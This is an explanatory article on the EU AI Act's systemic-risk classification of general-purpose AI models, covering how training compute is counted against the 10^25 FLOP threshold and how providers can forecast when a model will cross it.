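# Forecasting and handling a change of status under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose AI models

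## How the AI Act classifies models, and why a model's status can change

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on the development, sale and use of AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications or scores exams, and the rules for these depend largely on what people use them for. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which companies build such products, and its rules apply to the model itself, whatever it is used for.

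Chapter V of the AI Act divides general-purpose AI models into two classes. Providers of any such model have to document it and comply with copyright law. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further safety and security duties. A model can enter the systemic-risk class during training or long after its release. The provider usually has at most two weeks to notify the European Commission.

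A model's status depends on the AI Act, which is binding law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the Guidelines") explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines. A provider may follow a different interpretation but should expect to have to defend it. The Guidelines also contain most of the numbers and worked examples that the Act lacks, and the Commission can amend or withdraw them without new legislation.

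### Models, training and providers

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

That definition sets no numerical threshold, so the Guidelines supply a working test. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model's actual capabilities can override this test. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is broadly capable.

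FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions, multiplications and similar steps that a computer performs on numbers with a decimal point. The total number used to train a model is a rough measure of how much computation went into it. This is a count of operations, not a speed. The figure that matters most in Chapter V is 10^25, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. A single processor that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need more than 300 years to perform that many, while ten thousand of them would need less than twelve days.

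Developers usually train a large model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of text, images or other data well. The model gets most of its general ability from this stage. In post-training, they fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its answers or its success at tasks.

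In the Guidelines, the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run and treats all later development by the same provider, before or after release, as part of the same model. A provider that keeps training a released model therefore does not restart its compute count. Different considerations apply when another company modifies the model.

Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. The provider does not have to be in Europe. An American or Chinese company places its model on the Union market when it first opens it to EU customers. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly. The examples in its Guidelines include access through a programming interface, a download from a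 public repository, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. They also include some purely internal uses, where the model is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. An upstream developer can avoid being the provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. In that case, a downstream company that puts the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

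### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

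*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The Act does not list those tools, but under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Roughly speaking, that total includes all compute used to build the model's capabilities before deployment, not only the pre-training run.

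The other route to systemic-risk status is Article 51(1)(b), under which the Commission can decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the high-impact models. The Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include factors besides compute, such as the model's reach among users. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

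The two routes differ in timing. According to the Guidelines, a model that qualifies under point (a) is in the class from the moment it meets the condition, and no decision is needed. The provider therefore has to track whether its model meets the condition. Under point (b), the duties begin when the provider learns of the Commission's decision. The Commission notifies the provider in this case, but the provider may have had less influence over what prompted the decision.

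### What the presumption does

A legal presumption treats one fact as true once another fact, usually one that is easier to prove, has been established, unless the party concerned shows otherwise. Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. Without this presumption, the Commission would have to compare every large model with the most advanced ones itself, and it would have little to compare when a model was still in training.

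Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. In the Commission's view, the provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers that evidence.

The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model is in the class. That presumption may turn out to be wrong, as just described, and a model below the threshold may also be in the class. Suppose a developer used a very efficient training method to match the best models in the world with 8×10^24 FLOP. No presumption would apply, but the model would still have high-impact capabilities, so it would be in the class on the plain wording of Article 51(1)(a).

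It is less clear whether that developer must notify the Commission. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", and that condition is about capability. The Commission takes a narrower view in the Guidelines. Unless a delegated act (a legal act by which the Commission changes or supplements certain parts of the regulation) adds other benchmarks or thresholds, it recognises only two triggers for notification: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission would therefore probably not object if the efficient developer did not notify. This protection is limited, because the Guidelines do not bind the Court and the Commission could still designate the model.

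Relying on compute is a compromise. In explaining its lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The advantage of compute is that a provider can estimate it from its plans before training begins, when there are no test results.

### What can change a model's status

The most obvious source of change is the model itself. A provider might plan a pre-training run of 7×10^24 FLOP and correctly conclude that the model will stay under the threshold. A year later, it spends another 4×10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning for the same model. The total is now 1.1×10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies, even though neither stage reached the threshold alone. Capabilities can also rise faster than compute through better data or methods. A model's status can even change without further training if enough people and businesses come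 to depend on it, because the Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities.

The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises whenever the most advanced models improve, because the Act measures capabilities against those models. The Guidelines state that the term does not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities". A model that its provider never changes can fall from among the most advanced to the middle of the field in a year or two, but it does not automatically leave the systemic-risk class. Its training compute cannot decrease, so a model above 10^25 FLOP stays under the presumption however far its rivals have advanced. Their progress does, however, give the provider a stronger basis for arguing that its model no longer compares with the best.

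A model's status can also change because the Commission amends the rules. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, when necessary, to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators, so that the thresholds keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. A higher threshold would remove the presumption from some models, while a new benchmark could bring in models well below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also amend the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission's undated summary *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review", but the figure was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

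These changes can move a model toward systemic-risk status or away from it. Further training can only add to the compute count, which brings a model closer to the threshold for the presumption or further past it. Progress by other developers weakens the case for keeping an older model in the class. A change in the rule could bring models into the class or take them out, and could affect many on the same day.

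### What classification means for the provider

In principle, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The change affects open-source developers most. If they release a model under a free licence and make its weights and the required information public, the Act normally exempts them from the two documentation duties and,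 if they are based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative there. They lose these exemptions when the model is classified as having systemic risk, so they take on these duties and those in Article 55 at the same time.

### When the rules apply

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Since the same day, the Commission has been able to designate models and rule on providers' arguments under Article 52. Its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Guidelines stress that providers still had obligations during the year without enforcement. A provider that was training a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, or planning to train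 one, for release after that date was supposed to notify the Commission within two weeks.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and takes a broad view of what counts as one model, so it appears that a provider can keep training an older model without losing the later deadline. A model from a new large pre-training run would not get the extra time.

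The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed parts of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The postponements concern high-risk AI systems, whose main requirements now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Within Chapter V, it replaced one paragraph, Article 56(6), on codes of practice, the voluntary documents that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, but it can no longer approve one by implementing act and so give it general validity across the Union. The passage of the Guidelines that describes that power is therefore out of date. Articles 51, 52 and 55 remain as they were.

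## Counting the compute that decides a model's status

The presumption in Article 51(2) depends on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", but the articles of the AI Act do not explain which computation that covers. The closest thing to a definition is in *Recital 111* (European Commission's online text), one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties themselves. Under this recital, the cumulative amount includes computation for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

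That leaves many practical questions open, such as whether to count small experiments run before the main run, or the compute used to train an older model whose weights the developer started from. The European Commission answers most of these questions in an annex to the Guidelines. Its general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex gives examples of what to count and what to leave out. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because training methods vary so much and change so fast, and it warns that the exclusions may change too. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates the Guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a slip for 18 July 2025, since the Commission was still presenting the 2025 text on its website in August 2026.

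This broader count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A provider can therefore have two correct totals for the same model.

### What goes into the count

Compute that updates the model's parameters always counts. In each training step, the hardware runs examples through the model (the forward pass), measures the error, works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and changes the parameters. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all work this way. The purpose of the training makes no difference, so a provider should also count fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research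 Centre ("the JRC compute study"), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise against any exemption for safety training because safety methods can also raise capabilities and the two are often hard to tell apart. Their advice does not represent the Commission's position.

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is not publicly accessible. The provider should include the forward passes for all the samples it generated, including those it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10. All 100 count because the provider needed them to find the best 10. With strict filtering, discarded samples can account for most of the compute used to generate the data.

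If a provider merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a new model from the weights of an old one, it should include the compute used to train those weights in the resulting model's total. The Commission does not give a reason, but without this rule a provider could train several models separately, each below the threshold, and combine them without appearing to cross it.

Erben and colleagues would count less compute in some of these cases. If a developer builds one larger model from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, they recommend counting only the highest figure among the ten, 10^25, because combining models exploits existing abilities and does not necessarily create new ones. They admit that a developer could abuse this by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The annex instead suggests counting the sum, 10^26 FLOP. Where the merged models share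 a common base, Erben and colleagues count the base once. This also seems the natural reading of the annex, since the developer trained the base only once.

### What stays out

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer that collects text from the web cannot tell which pages a chatbot wrote or how much compute the chatbot used. This reasoning is weaker when a company generates a large dataset itself and then publishes it, since the company knows how much compute it used. The wording of the exclusion still seems to cover that case, and the annex does not specify when the data has to become public.

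Compute used for model evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) is also excluded as long as the testing is purely diagnostic, because measuring a model does not improve it. Testing is no longer purely diagnostic if the provider then trains the model on the results, and a cautious provider would count the compute used for it.

Compute used for exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data is not counted, because this work improves the model only through what people learn from it. For example, a developer might train fifty small models to find good settings for the main run, then use what it learned but none of the weights. The European Commission's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), proposed to leave out all activities before the large pre-training run. Under the final text, whether compute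 counts depends on how the work contributed to the model. A developer that reuses the weights of an early test model should therefore count the compute used to produce them, even though the test came before the main run.

The annex lists three more exclusions without giving reasons. One concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The compute that trained the parent does not count towards the student. Suppose a company trains a parent with 5×10^25 FLOP and distils it into a student with 10^24. The presumption covers the parent but not the student, although the student might still be classed as systemic-risk because of its capabilities. The exclusion covers only the parent's training, so if the parent also generates private training data for the student, those forward passes count towards the student as synthetic data generation.

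The Commission also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and value functions, which predict future scores. Erben and colleagues argue that it is exceptionally difficult to work out how much of the compute used for one model contributes to the quality of another, which would support both this exclusion and the one for distillation parents.

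The last exclusion is for recomputed activations. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses again. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them later. The extra operations don't change the trained model.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may use any method that is accurate enough. The European Commission describes two, one based on hardware and the other on the design of the model. The hardware-based formula is:

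C = N · L · H · U

C is the compute in FLOP. N is the number of processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one processor in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the processors achieved. If the number of processors changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second (300 TFLOP/s) and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

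Utilisation is the hardest of these values to know in advance. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically runs at 20% to 60% of peak speed. Processors lose time waiting for data to move through memory and for other calculations to finish.

The architecture-based method counts operations from the model's design. In general, this means multiplying the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For some large language models, a simple approximation is enough:

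C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. In the forward pass, the hardware multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because the hardware calculates how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. Two operations forward and four backward give the factor of 6. The factor is lower when a developer trains only part of a model. Erben and colleagues count four operations instead of six for each frozen parameter, because the hardware does not calculate updates for it.

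The approximation leaves out the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the tokens in a text to one another. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6%. But Meta trained that model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and attention takes more compute as texts get longer. Erben and colleagues recommend a finer formula if developers start to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The Commission's safeguard is weaker, because it only limits the formula to models whose number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. Models with billions of parameters easily meet this condition, even with very long inputs.

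Mixture-of-experts models need a different value for P. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A model might have 1 trillion parameters but use only 50 billion for each token. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9×10^25 FLOP with the total number of parameters and 4.5×10^24 with the active ones. Only the second figure reflects the operations the hardware performed, and it is below the threshold. The Commission's April 2025 draft defined P as the active parameters. In the final annex, P means all parameters, but the formula applies only to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A provider of a mixture-of-experts model should therefore use the general method and count the operations in each pass, which again means counting only the active parameters. Erben and colleagues reach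 the same result.

Both methods count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Processors can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each time the format halves, they can typically perform twice as many operations per second. The Commission does not explain why it ignores this difference, but Erben and colleagues explain that at the same FLOP count, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training, the same chips can perform about twice as many operations in the same time, and all of them count. H must also be the peak speed for the format the developer used. A provider that trained in 8-bit numbers but entered the 16-bit speed would report about half the true total.

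Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to 0.16 for experimental models with one-bit parameters. But they derive this figure from energy consumption, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts every operation equally.

### A worked example

In one hypothetical case, a provider builds a dense language model with 100 billion parameters. It first uses another model of the same size to generate 10 trillion synthetic tokens, keeps the best of them for the training set, and publishes none. It then pre-trains the new model on 15 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones it kept, and fine-tunes it on another 0.5 trillion.

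| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 | 9.0×10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 2.0×10^24 |
| Post-training | 6 × 10^11 × 5×10^11 | 0.3×10^24 |
| Total | | 1.13×10^25 |

The factor for synthetic data is 2 because generating text takes only forward passes. Pre-training and post-training together use 9.3×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25, and the synthetic data takes the model over it. If the provider had used a generating model one tenth the size, generating the data would have taken only 2×10^23 FLOP, and the total would have stayed below the threshold at 9.5×10^24.

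The provider can check the pre-training figure against its hardware records. Suppose it used 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for 64 days, or about 6.3 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s and 40% utilisation, the hardware formula also gives 9.0×10^24 FLOP. This agreement depends heavily on the utilisation figure. The same chip-hours would give about 7.8×10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation and 1.01×10^25 at 45%, which would put pre-training over the threshold even before adding any compute used for synthetic data.

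### When the error margin straddles the threshold

The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 10^25 FLOP, the true amount may lie between 7×10^24 and 1.3×10^25. The April 2025 draft presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission explains the wider margin by noting that compute is hard to estimate precisely, especially before training is complete, when the duty to notify may already apply. Providers should document their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

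The margin only sets how accurate the estimate must be and doesn't change the threshold. For any reported figure between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25, the true amount could be above or below the threshold.

The annex has no rule for such cases. Its reference to the provider's best judgement suggests that the central estimate counts, so a provider with an honest estimate of 9.5×10^24 FLOP would not have to treat its model as over the threshold. But if the model actually used 1.05×10^25, the presumption still applies, and the provider depends on the Commission accepting the mistake as reasonable. A provider also cannot choose a convenient figure within the margin, such as reporting 9×10^24 when its best estimate is 1.13×10^25, merely because the two are less than 30% apart.

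Identifying the source of the uncertainty often helps. In the example, the total of 1.13×10^25 FLOP has a margin from 7.9×10^24 to 1.47×10^25, which includes the threshold. The provider can count its training tokens almost exactly, so most of the uncertainty lies in the synthetic data. Pre-training and post-training used 9.3×10^24 FLOP, so the total stays below the threshold only if the synthetic data took no more than 7×10^23, or 3.5 trillion generated tokens instead of 10 trillion. A provider with even rough records would know that it had generated more than 3.5 trillion.

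### Reinforcement-learning rollouts

The most important gap in the annex concerns reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the developer scores the attempts, called rollouts. The compute used to adjust the parameters in response to the scores clearly counts, but the annex does not mention the forward passes that produce the rollouts.

The case for counting rollouts is strong. They contribute to the model's capabilities, which is the Commission's general test, and they closely resemble private synthetic data, including the samples that the developer discards. Erben and colleagues would also count them, because the model's current state determines what they contain and another developer could not simply reuse them. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP,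 while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

The gap is usually smaller for language models, but it can still decide a model's status. If the developer trains once on every token that the model generates, each token takes two operations per parameter for the rollout and six for the update, so a count that leaves out the rollouts misses a quarter of the total. If the developer trains on only one token in ten, the rollouts take more than three times as much compute as the updates. Suppose the 0.5 trillion post-training tokens in the example were kept from 5 trillion tokens of rollouts. The rollouts would add 10^24 FLOP. Even if the provider had generated no synthetic data for pre-training, its total would be 1.03×10^25, again over the threshold.

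The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but does not expressly exclude the forward passes in which the reward model scores each rollout. The general rule suggests that these count. Erben and colleagues would likewise count the use of a fixed preference model but not its training. Where two models improve each other during training, however, they would count the training of both, an exception the annex does not contain.

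How much this matters depends on how developers divide their compute between pre-training and post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B, while the Chinese company DeepSeek devoted roughly 20% of its compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, to post-training. They say they have little insight into how companies train models to reason, and they do not offer definitive guidance on it.

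### Counting by default and reporting both estimates

The JRC compute study proposes a shorter test than the Commission's list of examples. Computation counts by default if it directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, the provider counts computation that either updates those parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. With this test, regulators would not need a new rule for every new training technique.

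For synthetic data, this test gives a different result from the annex. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable data, private or public, because other developers could train on the same data and because auditing a dataset for model-written text is difficult. The total for the model in the worked example would then be 9.3×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 expressly lists synthetic data generation, so a provider that followed their advice would have a weak case.

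A company that buys a synthetic dataset may not know how many samples the seller discarded. The Commission's April 2025 draft allowed reasonable estimates in such cases if the company documented its method. The final annex does not repeat this, so the buyer has to rely on the general 30% margin.

Erben and colleagues also want every provider to report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, whereas the Commission lets providers choose one. Each method can miss something that the other captures. Hardware records cover almost everything that ran on the chips, including techniques the provider forgot to list, but they don't easily show which operations belong to which activity. This is a drawback because the Guidelines require providers to separate evaluations and other excluded work from the rest. An architecture-based estimate keeps the activities separate but is only as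 complete as the provider's list of them.

Erben and colleagues had both estimates for 23 models, and the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose combining the estimates into a single figure, but they recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two estimates) in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ, in the annex. If one method gives 7.2×10^24 FLOP and the other 1.44×10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02×10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.6×10^24, so the choice of average would decide whether the presumption applies.

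Erben and colleagues' proposal to spare providers detailed tracking of small items has a similar weakness. It would exempt operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. They argue that errors of this size hardly matter when thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. That is true for a model at 5×10^25 FLOP, but not for the one in the worked example, where synthetic data makes up about 18% of the total and the model would not cross the threshold without it.

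### Checking a declared figure

Under Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act, providers must record the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The Commission can also demand further information under Article 91. It can therefore compare a provider's hardware-based and architecture-based compute estimates and calculate another from energy use. Erben and colleagues consider this the most practical form of verification because it needs no new legal powers.

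The method would expose only gross understatement. The two standard estimates can legitimately differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance only if it exceeded a factor of ten. A provider that declared 9×10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.13×10^25 would therefore not be flagged. The method also depends on figures that the provider supplies, so a provider that falsified all of them consistently could escape detection.

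Records from cloud companies would be more independent. Many developers rent their processors from these companies, which already keep usage data for billing. A regulator could use this data to calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to a cloud company's records. Some developers also own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that own them. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary arrangement, in which a provider asks its cloud company for data to support its own declaration.

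Regulators could also estimate compute from a model's performance. Scaling laws, which are fairly regular relationships between pre-training compute and how well a model predicts text, can help to identify models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. But this approach mainly estimates pre-training compute, which was below the threshold in the worked example.

Finding training runs that a provider has not declared requires other tools. Erben and colleagues discuss identity checks on large cloud customers, similar to those banks make against money laundering, and a register of large computing clusters and their owners. Hardware that logged training activity on the chip would give much stronger assurance, but the technology is not ready. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and Article 87 of the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower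 directive to breaches of the Act. For models near the threshold, employees may be the most useful source, because they can know about discarded synthetic data or uncounted rollouts that an outsider could not measure.

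## Forecasting whether future training runs will cross the threshold

Providers can estimate a training run's compute in advance by entering planned figures instead of recorded ones into the same formulas. The Commission expects them to make this forecast. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission reasons that training a large model requires "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can foresee crossing the threshold. The forecast gets less reliable the further ahead the provider looks.

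### Projecting the compute for a planned run

Suppose a company has 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips and plans to pre-train a language model on them for 50 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, and the engineers expect to achieve 40% of that. The cluster then performs about 1.4×10^23 FLOP a day, so pre-training will take about 7×10^24 FLOP. The company has also reserved the cluster for one week of post-training, which adds roughly 10^24 FLOP. The forecast total is about 8×10^24 FLOP.

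At this rate, the cluster passes 10^25 FLOP on the 72nd day. The planned run takes 57 days, so the company can extend it by about two weeks before the presumption applies.

The company can check the forecast against the model's design. Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens also takes 7×10^24 FLOP. If the research team has since decided to use 20 trillion tokens, pre-training will take 8.4×10^24 FLOP and 60 days, and the hardware plan is out of date.

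The provider learns these figures gradually. According to Erben and colleagues, three to twelve months before training starts, a developer knows the model's approximate size and the maximum compute that could be available. It settles the architecture and the amount of data one to three months ahead, and tests its settings in small experiments two to six weeks ahead. It commits the hardware and fixes the configuration in the last two weeks or so. These timelines are approximate, since companies reveal little about how they plan.

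Chip orders give the earliest warning. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that the H100 was first available in September 2022 but dates its effect on published models to July 2023, because developers need time to train on new chips and release the results. A company that orders chips today may therefore have most of a year before it finishes a model trained on them.

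However, an order shows only how much compute the company could use. Epoch AI, in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or serving customers. Exploratory experiments don't count toward the threshold, so a provider should include in its forecast only the chips it will reserve for the model itself.

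The main uncertainties are utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation usually ranges from 20% to 60%, which alone could change the result by a factor of three, although a company that has trained on similar hardware will know its own figure much more precisely. Large runs usually last two to four months. Hardware failures matter little. Erben and colleagues report that chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but that this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

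Switching to a lower-precision number format can also make a forecast wrong. A company that moves to 8-bit training can't just double its estimate to match the higher peak speed, because utilisation may fall. Epoch AI treats 16-bit training at 50% utilisation and 8-bit training at 25% as equivalent in its projections. A provider that changes format should measure the new utilisation in a short test run.

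Careful forecasts matter most to companies with a few thousand chips, since the largest developers have little left to forecast. At 40% utilisation, about 2,900 H100s can reach the threshold in 100 days. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 similar chips, and a cluster of that many H100s would take about 143 days. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would take 18. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. If a developer could train one model on all of it at the same utilisation, the model would cross the threshold in less than five hours.

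### Turning the estimate into a probability

An estimate of 8×10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but it doesn't tell the company how likely it is to stay there. For that, the company also needs a measure of how wrong the estimate could be. A log-normal distribution suits this purpose, because total compute is the product of several uncertain numbers. Under this distribution, the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve, so the total is as likely to exceed 1.25 times the median as to fall below the median divided by 1.25. The chance of crossing is:

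P = 1 − Φ(ln(10^25 / M) / s)

M is the median estimate and s is the spread, measured as the standard deviation of the logarithm. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point and is available in any spreadsheet.

If the median is 8×10^24 FLOP and the spread is 0.25, the total has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between 6.2×10^24 and 1.03×10^25 FLOP. The ratio of the threshold to the median is 10/8. Its natural logarithm is 0.223, and dividing that by the spread gives 0.89. About 81% of the bell curve lies below that point, so the chance of crossing is about 19%.

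The company can estimate the spread by combining the spreads of the forecast's inputs. If it assigns a spread of 0.20 to utilisation and 0.15 to the length of the run, and the two errors are independent, the combined spread is the square root of 0.20² + 0.15², or 0.25. Comparing forecasts for earlier runs with the compute those runs actually used would be better, but a company close to the threshold for the first time may have few such runs.

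The post-training budget changes the result quickly. In the example, each extra week on the cluster adds about 10^24 FLOP. If the spread stays at 0.25, the chances are:

| Time reserved for post-training | Median total (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8×10^24 | 19% |
| 2 weeks | 9×10^24 | 34% |
| 3 weeks | 10^25 | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 1.1×10^25 | 65% |

The pre-training plan is the same in every row. A company that forecasts only its pre-training run would miss the entire change.

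When the median is below the threshold, greater uncertainty also raises the chance of crossing it. With the original median of 8×10^24 FLOP, increasing the spread from 0.10 to 0.50 raises that chance from about 1% to 33%.

The company should repeat the calculation during training, when part of the total is no longer uncertain. Suppose it has used 4×10^24 FLOP and still expects to need another 4×10^24. The model will cross the threshold only if the remaining work takes at least 1.5 times as much compute as planned. With the same spread of 0.25 for the remaining work, the chance of crossing falls from 19% to about 5%.

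The formula treats the length of a run as outside the provider's control, but the provider decides when to stop. If the model is still improving on day 57, managers may well extend the run, which would make a crossing more likely than the formula's estimate. They could also rule out a crossing by setting a firm limit of, say, 9×10^24 FLOP and monitoring compute use. How likely a crossing must be before the provider has to notify the Commission is a legal question.

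### Estimating when a later run will cross

A company that has no detailed plan for its next few models can still extrapolate from its past ones. Let C0 be its largest run so far and g the factor by which its largest run grows each year. After t years, the largest run will take C0 × g^t FLOP. Setting this equal to 10^25 and solving for t gives:

t = ln(10^25 / C0) / ln(g)

A company at 10^24 FLOP will reach the threshold in about 1.5 years if it multiplies its training compute by 4.5 each year, or in about 2.1 years if it multiplies it by 3. A comment on the forum post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* puts the pre-training compute of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, at about 3×10^24 FLOP each. A company starting from that level would reach the threshold in about ten months at the faster rate and thirteen at the slower one.

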